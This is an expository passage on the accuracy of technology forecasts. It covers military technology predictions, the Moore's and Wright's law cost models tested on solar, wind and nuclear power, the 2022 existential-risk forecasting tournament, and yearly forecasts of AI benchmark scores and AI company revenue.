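Assessors could give partial credit in steps of about 0.25. A statement might be "half true" and earn 0.5, for example, if the technology did one of the two jobs predicted for it. But 71 of the 81 statements got either 0 or 1.

The mean score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti consider this broadly in line with two earlier studies of forecasts looking more than twenty years ahead, including one in which 13 of 18 predictions about mental health care proved right. Fye and colleagues found a success rate of only 14% for technology forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead, but they required an event to happen close to its predicted date, while Kott and Perconti only required a technology to exist by 2020. Kott and Perconti's test is also more lenient than O'Hanlon's grading. A working prototype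 of a microwave weapon would pass it, even if no army had found much use for the weapon.

By another measure, 89% of the statements were good, because they pointed to research areas that had made significant progress and were still attracting investment. This standard is generous, since in 2018 the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives, would probably have counted as a promising direction. According to Lin, the US Navy cancelled its rail gun in 2021 after spending about $500 million on it over fifteen years. O'Hanlon had expected only moderate progress in electric guns.

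Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technologies were more accurate than those about physical technologies. The 38 statements about information technologies, such as sensors, cyberattack and command networks, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it resembles Albright's finding that forecasts about computing did best. Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious, but they suspect differences in the nature and maturity of the technologies. They did not sort the statements by how radical the advances were, so their results don't show whether incremental advances were easier to predict.

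The statements show that some other forecasters anticipated the developments in cyberattack that surprised O'Hanlon. Both Peters's novel and the 1996 think-tank report, by Michael Vickers, described computer viruses that could destroy distant machines over a network. Vickers also expected attackers to feed an enemy's information systems false reports about where forces were. The eight statements on cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.94. O'Hanlon's own book was among the sources for a statement that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets. He seems to have foreseen much of what drones could do but underestimated how much they would matter.

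The study has no baseline for its score of 0.76. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists it among several studies that lack baselines, stated probabilities and precise wording. Nearly all of the 81 statements say that something will exist, so a person who agreed with every one would also have scored 0.76. A fairer test would have included more technologies that the forecasters had considered and rejected. The list has only a handful, all from O'Hanlon. Because 33 of the statements draw on his book, the study is also not fully independent of his retrospective.

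Kott and Perconti did not count false negatives. They call this perhaps their study's most profound limitation, since a country that fails to anticipate an important weapon may first encounter it in an enemy's hands. Their later paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), puts accuracy at "76% or better", depending on how accuracy is defined.

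Kott has also argued that breakthroughs need not make the future less predictable. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019), he describes plotting the power of mobile direct-fire weapons, from archers in 1300 to modern tanks. He measured power as the energy they can direct at a target relative to their weight. Each technology improved quickly for a time, then levelled off until another overtook it. The combined curve was fairly smooth, and Kott concludes that a regular supply of disruptive inventions keeps such trends going. On this view, a forecaster could predict the overall performance of future weapons without knowing which invention would provide it.

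Even this curve bends sharply. Power doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. A forecaster in 1830 who extended the old trend by 60 years would have expected weapons to become twice as powerful, but on the new trend they became sixteen times as powerful.

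## Forecasts of solar, wind and other energy costs

Energy allows a harder test of trend extrapolation than Kott's single curve through seven centuries of weapons, because researchers have yearly costs for many technologies and can check thousands of forecasts against them. Solar power is also a clear case of incremental advances adding up to something large. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, in 2013 dollars. From 1980 onward, the price fell by about 10% a year on average as manufacturers refined an existing product.

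Solar and wind power eventually became cheap enough to undercut fossil fuels, much as aeroplanes eventually gained the range to cross the Atlantic. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity for less than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026). Experts had mostly expected costs to fall, but badly underestimated how fast.

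### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two simple rules describe how the cost of a technology falls. Moore's law, in the general form that forecasters use, assumes that cost falls by a fixed share each year:

cost after t years = starting cost × (1 − r)ᵗ

Here r is the share by which the cost falls each year. At 10% a year, a $100 product costs $90 after one year, $81 after two and about $35 after ten.

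Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 from the costs of building aeroplanes, leaves out time. It assumes that cost falls by a fixed share whenever cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting production)⁻ʷ

The share that each doubling takes off the cost is the *learning rate*, which equals 1 − 2⁻ʷ. A learning rate of 20%, the figure people usually quote for solar panels, corresponds to a w of about 0.32. For a product that costs $100 when manufacturers have made 1,000 units, it gives these costs:

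| Doublings | Units made so far | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100.00 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $80.00 |
| 2 | 4,000 | $64.00 |
| 3 | 8,000 | $51.20 |
| 5 | 32,000 | $32.77 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | $10.74 |

Each doubling of cumulative production requires as many new units as all producers have made so far, so the first few doublings are easy to reach and later ones need a mass market.

If production grows at a steady rate, the two rules give the same forecast. Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years. With a 20% learning rate, costs then fall by about 7% a year, which a forecaster using Moore's law would see as a steady trend. If production started doubling every two years, Wright's law would imply a fall of almost 11% a year, while Moore's law would still imply 7%. Governments can bring costs down sooner by paying for more production if Wright's law holds, but not if costs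 depend only on the date, as they do under Moore's law.

### Testing the rules on past costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They used backtesting, also called hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula only to data up to a chosen year, forecasting later costs and comparing those forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for other years.

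Nagy and colleagues also tried four other formulas. One used annual production instead of the cumulative total, and another combined Moore's and Wright's laws. The combination fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly mainly because production of nearly every technology had grown at a roughly steady rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly ahead. When one law made a large error, the other usually made one of similar size in the same direction.

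Errors grew with the forecast horizon. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by 2.5% a year. Using data up to 2009, they projected that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grew from a factor of two in either direction for 2020 to a factor of five or more for 2030.

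A rough check suggests that this forecast was too optimistic about large solar installations, by less than a factor of two. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of electricity from these installations at about two-thirds of the household cost, so their trend implies a little over 2 cents in 2025, halfway between their two dates. The actual world average was 4.4 cents, in dollars that had lost some value since the forecast.

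Farmer and Lafond studied error growth more closely, using 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, out of an initial 66. Their version of Moore's law is a random walk with drift, in which each year's cost equals the previous year's cost plus the average trend and a random shock that has a permanent effect. Costs are on a logarithmic scale, so errors are proportional. They estimated each trend from only the five most recent yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years.

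In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error grows in proportion to h + h²/m, where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from error in the estimated trend, which matters more with each additional year. With m at 5, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so it is about nine times as large twenty years ahead as one year ahead. Using 16 yearly changes instead of five cuts the twenty-year value from 100 to 45.

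Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicted. Unusually good or bad years tended to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this. The corrected model matched the errors well at almost every forecast horizon, although progress tended to be a little slower than forecast beyond eleven years, where data were scarce. The researchers could then attach probabilities to new forecasts. Using prices up to 2013, they estimated only about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

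Costs that fell faster also fluctuated more, but transistor costs fluctuated less than solar panel costs when measured in years of progress. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year and that a typical fluctuation equaled about half a year of progress, compared with a year and a half for solar panels. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about a chip's price in any one year and still be nearly right about when it would reach a given price. This makes the larger fluctuations mostly consistent with Albright's finding that forecasts about computing did best.

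### Experts compared with the rules

Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared the rules directly with expert judgment in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). The expert forecasts came from elicitations, structured surveys that ask specialists for a best guess and a range of possible costs. The other forecasts came from four statistical models based on Moore's or Wright's law. The researchers ran the models as if from various past dates, at most ten years back, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

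CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary of the study, lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen from water. Each forecast had a range from its 5th to its 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost nine times out of ten if the forecasts are well calibrated. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' middle estimates were closer to it for five of the six technologies.

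However, both methods' middle forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was likely because the whole energy sector changed as governments supported clean energy and markets responded.

This is a small test, and its six results are not independent, since the same policies affected several of the technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from a research centre involved in the work, adds that the researchers do not take the results as evidence that models generally beat experts.

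Energy models projected that solar costs would fall by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a summary of research by Way and others. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the first rate lowers costs by 23% and the second by 80%.

In *A Decade of Transformation*, a video from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the researcher Ryan Wiser looks back on a study he worked on ten years earlier. He and his colleagues had expected large American solar projects to cost about $2,500 per kilowatt of capacity in 2050. By 2022 the cost was about $1,000.

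Wind experts made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In 2015 researchers asked them for a middle estimate of future costs and a low estimate, which they thought costs had only a 10% chance of falling below. By 2019 costs were below even the low estimates, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021). The paper lists competitive auctions, larger turbines and low interest rates among the possible reasons.

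Trend extrapolation would not have done much better. Onshore wind costs fell by 35% to 46% for each doubling of cumulative capacity in those years, two to four times the long-run learning rate, so a forecaster using Wright's law would have missed the acceleration too. By some estimates, offshore wind had been getting more expensive before 2014, so a trend line might have projected rising costs, while the experts at least expected costs to fall. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were about half what they had been five years earlier. They expected roughly the same percentage reductions as before, but from a much lower starting point.

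Forecasters may be this cautious partly because they fear ridicule. Ajay Gambhir, who studies methods of forecasting energy costs, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast.

### Recent forecasts

Forecasters have since become more optimistic, but perhaps not enough. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 150 scenarios for solar, wind and battery costs from 40 studies published since 2020. Most of the projected costs for 2050 were close to what buyers already pay. For large American solar plants, the projected cost in 2050 was 30% above the current one, so assuming no change would be more optimistic. The pessimism is less clear for onshore wind, where the range of costs projected for 2030 lies entirely within the current range.

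These comparisons don't settle how accurate the projections are, because 2030 and 2050 have not arrived. If costs stopped falling tomorrow, many of the projections would turn out about right. Batteries are a clearer example of prices falling faster than forecast. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts relating to electric trucks, which together put battery packs at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024.

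*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* describes costs as stabilising after more than a decade of steep declines. Solar electricity cost the same in 2025 as in 2024, hydropower and geothermal power became more expensive, and wind power kept getting cheaper. One flat year is well within the fluctuations that Farmer and Lafond found, so it is weak evidence that the solar trend has ended. But costs may have floors, set by materials or by parts of a project that do not get cheaper with practice. *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025) forecasts each component of cost separately and concludes that solar will probably get cheaper still, while wind may soon reach its floor.

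Forecasters could also overcorrect. Clean Air Task Force's *Forecast with caution* (2023) uses offshore wind to warn planners against relying on a single optimistic projection, and recommends that they also consider scenarios in which costs fall slightly or rise moderately.

### Nuclear power and technologies without a history

Nuclear power started at about the same time as solar power, but Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States fluctuated widely and generally rose by a factor of two or three. Experts overestimated solar costs, but for several decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. They therefore can't correct for past mistakes simply by assuming that every energy technology will get cheaper faster than they think.

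Nuclear power is also missing from the main results of Farmer and Lafond's test, because it was one of the 13 technologies they dropped for lack of clear improvement. They chose which technologies to drop using each one's full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. This mild form of choosing cases by their outcome probably makes Moore's law look more reliable than it would have been in practice. However, their basic results held when they left out various parts of the data.

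Both backtests also have survivorship bias. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures. A product that failed after three years would not qualify, and people rarely compile long records for products nobody buys. The backtests therefore measure how well the rules work for technologies that last, which is less useful to an investor who doesn't yet know which technologies will last.

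Forecasters can fit neither rule to a technology that nobody has made. In 1950, solar panels had no price trend to extrapolate and no production to double. Even after a technology's first few sales, forecasters have little data. *The structure of technological learning* finds that forecasts for electrolysers differ substantially even with the same learning rate, depending, for example, on whether forecasters assume that manufacturers in one region learn from those in another.

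Experts may be more useful at this stage if they rate a technology's characteristics instead of estimating its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which they rate how complex a design is and how much it must change from site to site. Researchers then look up the learning rates of older technologies with similar ratings. When they tested this on three technologies that had already succeeded well enough to have a cost record (solar panels, onshore wind, and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat), the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

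## The 2022 tournament that underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked the same group of people about AI, clean energy, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The group underestimated AI and overestimated two climate technologies, so general optimism or caution can't explain both errors.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

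### Prizes for accuracy and persuasion

Eighty of the participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The other 89 were experts, who typically worked in university departments, research labs or think tanks. The hope, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good predictions.

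*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's main stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Next, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated the questions again and revised their forecasts.

The organizers offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Outcomes as distant as 2100 would be known too late to award prizes, so for distant questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what others will forecast.

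### Benchmark scores and Olympiad gold

Three of the AI questions were about benchmark scores. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text. The fourth question was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

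| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecaster can reasonably give a low probability to the outcome that occurs. Someone who divides the possible scores into ten bands they consider equally likely will give 10% to whichever band proves right. The institute's summary gives the three benchmark probabilities but not the range of scores each one covers, so the superforecasters' 9.3% on MATH could reflect either a poor forecast or a narrow band.

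Other details of the MATH forecasts suggest that the experts really did underestimate progress. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that their median forecast for 2024 was 80%, and that they saw only a 5% chance of a score above 95%. A question about the same benchmark on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8%. If the tournament used a similar figure, the result was about 15 points above the experts' median and just below the 95% score they thought unlikely to be exceeded.

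These numbers also help narrow down the missing range. The experts gave a score of 94.8% or more only about a 5% chance, so the range they gave a 21.4% chance must include lower scores too. A range of 90% or more would fit, because the experts gave such a score about a 20% chance if their probability was spread evenly between 80% and 95%. The range hardly matters for QuALITY, because giving a 43.5% chance to something that happened is only a small error.

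The superforecasters had started much lower, giving only a 5% chance in their first forecasts to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. In July 2022, Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7% to 50% in one step. Steinhardt suggests that some superforecasters may have run out of time before the first deadline, and that the experts may have looked better simply because they had heard about Minerva. One participant later pointed to other forecasters' earlier underestimates of MATH scores and warned against repeating them.

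The Olympiad forecasts don't have the problem of an unknown range, because AI either reached gold by 2025 or did not. They were also the lowest of the four. But a single surprise can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, and those with a 2.3% chance about one time in 43.

Low expectations were common in 2022. The Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes a forecast from that February by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. This is a different test from gold, which a contestant can win without solving the hardest problem. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof and a companion geometry program finished one point short of gold, and in 2025 traders on the market put the chance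 of an AI winning gold by the end of that year at 82%.

Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had yet scored high enough for gold. That July, an experimental language model from OpenAI earned 35 of 42 points, enough for gold, according to an announcement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. The market had therefore corrected most of the error in the 2022 forecasts before the result, but only after AI had nearly reached a gold-level score.

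### Underestimating the growth of spending

The participants also expected AI developers to scale up their systems slowly. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power and money used to develop AI. The ranges below show annual growth in spending on the largest training run and how many times more efficient AI algorithms become each year.

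| | Epoch AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |

Over eight years, spending slightly more than doubles if it grows by 11% a year and increases tenfold if it grows by 34%. Participants who expected low spending argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that faster growth could not last and that large companies were cutting costs.

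These forecasts may help explain why the predicted benchmark scores were too low, since people who expect smaller training runs will naturally expect weaker models. They don't show how much of the error came from this. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, and the experts in this comparison included people from outside AI.

### Green hydrogen and direct air capture

By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and direct air capture. Green hydrogen is made by splitting water with renewable electricity, and direct air capture uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

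| | Actual, 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Hydrogen cost more than twice as much as the experts expected. The superforecasters' median forecast for direct air capture was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

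These errors are hard to compare with the ones about AI, because the institute reports the AI results as probabilities and the climate results as medians. A median doesn't show how sure a forecaster was, so someone whose median was 0.32 million tonnes might still have thought there was a considerable chance that the industry would capture almost nothing.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all questions in their fields, experts were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have been at about the 3rd percentile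 of the tournament.

### Why simple baselines did so well

Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended past trends. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and many others were about quantities that changed slowly or kept to their existing trend.

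A no-change forecast does very well on unlikely events for the same reason that Gilbert's "no tornado" forecast did, but it would have done much worse on the AI questions. The MATH record was 50% in the summer of 2022, and AI later reached 94.8%. A no-change forecast would therefore have been about 45 points too low, three times the error of the experts' median forecast. The overall result is thus weak evidence about who would best forecast fast-moving technology.

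The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change baseline, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

A median forecast tends to be more accurate than individual forecasts when people err in different directions. Suppose three people predict that hydrogen will cost $3, $5 and $10, and it costs $6. They are off by $2.67 on average, but their median is off by only $1. If they had predicted $2, $3 and $4 instead, the median would have been off by $3, the same as their average error. The large errors in the medians for hydrogen and direct air capture suggest that many participants were too optimistic, which combining their forecasts could not correct.

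### Unproven technology and other explanations

These results could mean that forecasters underestimate incremental progress and overestimate unproven technology. But the institute did not sort its questions by how radical each advance was, so this interpretation depends on sorting them in hindsight.

When the six questions are sorted by their wording, as Lerch and colleagues recommend, the errors on incremental advances do not all run in one direction. Five of the questions are about incremental advances, because they ask how far a measure already in use will move: three benchmark scores, a cost and a yearly tonnage. Participants expected too little progress on the three benchmarks and too much on the cost and the tonnage. Only the Olympiad gold question asked about something that had never been done, and both groups gave that advance the lowest probability.

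The idea works somewhat better if "unproven" means that a technology has not yet become an established industry. Atouife and Jenkins (2024) place direct air capture and electrolysis, the process for making green hydrogen, at an early stage, when governments pay for the first plants in the hope that experience will lower costs. Costs can't fall much through Wright's law until somebody builds those plants. But large language models were hardly an established industry in 2022 either, since OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament ended. Electrolysis has also sometimes done better than forecast. In Meng and colleagues' study of energy forecasts, at least one of the two kinds of electrolyser was cheaper by 2019 than experts had predicted.

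Another possibility is that people underestimate digital technology and overestimate physical technology. Developers can copy software almost for free, while hydrogen producers have to build each plant. Clean Air Task Force's *2024 Impact Report* (2025) describes clean-energy projects that ran into permitting problems that year, some of them also slowed by inflation, but it reports record deployment of wind, solar and batteries too. Those are also physical technologies, and experts had repeatedly underestimated how fast their costs would fall. Being physical therefore doesn't fully explain the climate errors, though it may matter more for technologies that need large, custom-built plants than for mass-produced panels and batteries.

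Funding probably explains more of the forecasting error for AI than for climate technology. Participants expected AI spending to grow much more slowly than Epoch AI estimated, and scaling depends largely on spending. A simple lack of support doesn't explain the climate errors, since Atouife and Jenkins say both climate technologies had significant policy backing. That backing may even have made participants too optimistic, because a subsidy can change a forecast immediately but takes years to produce a working plant.

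The questions also measured different kinds of success. A single system can set a benchmark record, whereas the tonnage captured by direct air capture depends on how many plants companies have built and how well they all run. A forecaster could be equally right about the engineering in both fields and still underestimate the AI record and overestimate the total tonnage.

Six questions are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially since their outcomes are not independent. Better language models can raise scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY at once, and energy prices and construction costs affect both climate technologies. The evidence is closer to one surprise about AI and one about climate technology. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need forecasts for many more technologies, including young digital ones that failed and young physical ones that succeeded.

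### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organizers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserved more trust. Domain experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

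The 38 answers have not settled the argument. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks, the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The experts came closer on the AI benchmarks and were also more worried about AI, but their accuracy does not prove that their worry is justified. Extinction depends on much more than how well a model does mathematics, including whether people can control it.

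Karger and colleagues suggest why short-run questions may not identify the better long-run forecasters. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. If people who disagree about 2100 mostly agree about 2024, we can't tell from the events of 2024 which of them is right about 2100.

More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five of the experts answered.

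## Yearly forecasts of AI benchmark scores, 2021 to 2026

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted AI scores two or more years ahead, so a small mistake about the pace of progress had time to grow. Since 2021, other forecasters have predicted benchmark scores about a year ahead. Their errors have mostly shrunk, though some recent forecasts have been as far off as the early ones.

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

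In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict what the record score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He had helped create two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The prizes for each benchmark totalled $5,000, divided among 60 to 70 people over four years.

When forecasters made their predictions, AI systems could solve 6.9% of the MATH problems. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best score by then was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters were much closer on a video-recognition benchmark, where they predicted 73.0% and the best score was 75.3%. They slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would do on pictures altered to fool them, predicting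 70.4% when the best score was 66.6%.

The size of the MATH error depended on the deadline. Google published its record-setting Minerva model on the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited one more day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been six points too high instead of 38 points too low. Still, Minerva's score came years earlier than the forecasters expected. They had predicted 52% for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high.

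Better-paid forecasters did not expect this either. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group put the chance of a score above 50% at only about one in four, even with those extra years.

Some forecasters did better in the next round. By June 2023 the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that Steinhardt's forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were well calibrated. The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

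Steinhardt attributed about 11 points of the rise on MATH to a bigger model, better trained on more data, and another 8 to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. Having less mathematical training data lowered the score by about a point. On MMLU, the gains came mainly from scaling. Most of that year's progress therefore came from incremental changes in method, and a forecaster who listed the likely improvements one by one could get close to the total.

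A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak evidence that the crowd had overestimated how fast AI would progress (cited in Open Philanthropy, 2023).

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the online publication AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the coming year. It received 421 responses, mostly from people who followed it on X or subscribed to its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

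This was an unusual group, more junior than a panel of senior scientists and more convinced that AI would advance quickly. Its median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems in Python | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
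| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that the AI system starts with, and 1 matches a human expert's solution, so the scores are not percentages.

The median forecast beat a no-change baseline on all five benchmarks. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament had failed to beat such a baseline across their much wider set of questions. On SWE-bench Verified, the margin was small for anyone who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record to 71.7% while the survey was open. A forecast of no further change would then have been wrong by 9 points, compared with 7 for the median forecast.

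The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Pooling the two groups cancelled most of the error.

On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents expected fast progress because AI companies work hard to raise their scores on it. Others had noticed that benchmark scores tend to climb quickly once they pass halfway. Epoch AI finds both arguments sound and is puzzled that the score was not closer to 90%. Respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low often called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from past scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

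About a third of respondents added 80% intervals. The share of intervals that contained the true score averaged 81%, ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This average is weak evidence of good calibration, despite being close to 80%, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome. The survey therefore provides at most five tests of calibration, and those are not independent.

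### Risk levels and revenue

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. OpenAI's framework at the time had four levels, from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that model autonomy would do the same, and a 30% chance that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise from medium to high. All three levels rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before forecasts about it could be scored.

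Together, these three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to tell us much about skill. Still, the lowest probability was for the question closest to a breakthrough, since one way for a model to reach "high" was to help people with only basic training create a biological or chemical threat.

Forecasters did worst on revenue. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's sales from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true figure for December 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The low starting figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple,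 which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the corrected starting figure, but it grew by a factor of 4.8.

This was a trend in an existing quantity, so it counts as incremental, yet the forecasts were about half the true value. The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

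### How saturation bends a steady trend

A percentage score can't pass 100%, so even steady improvement in ability will eventually stop showing up in the score. Benchmark scores therefore tend to follow an S-curve, slow at the bottom, steep in the middle and slow again near the top. A common formula for such a curve is:

score = 100% ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Here *a* is the system's ability relative to the difficulty of the test, and a score of 50% corresponds to an ability of zero. If ability rises by exactly one unit a year, the score moves like this:

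| Year | Ability | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

A forecaster who extends the latest gain in a straight line will be too low in year 1, predicting 19% for year 2, and too high in year 4, predicting 96% for year 5, even though nothing about the technology has changed between the two forecasts.

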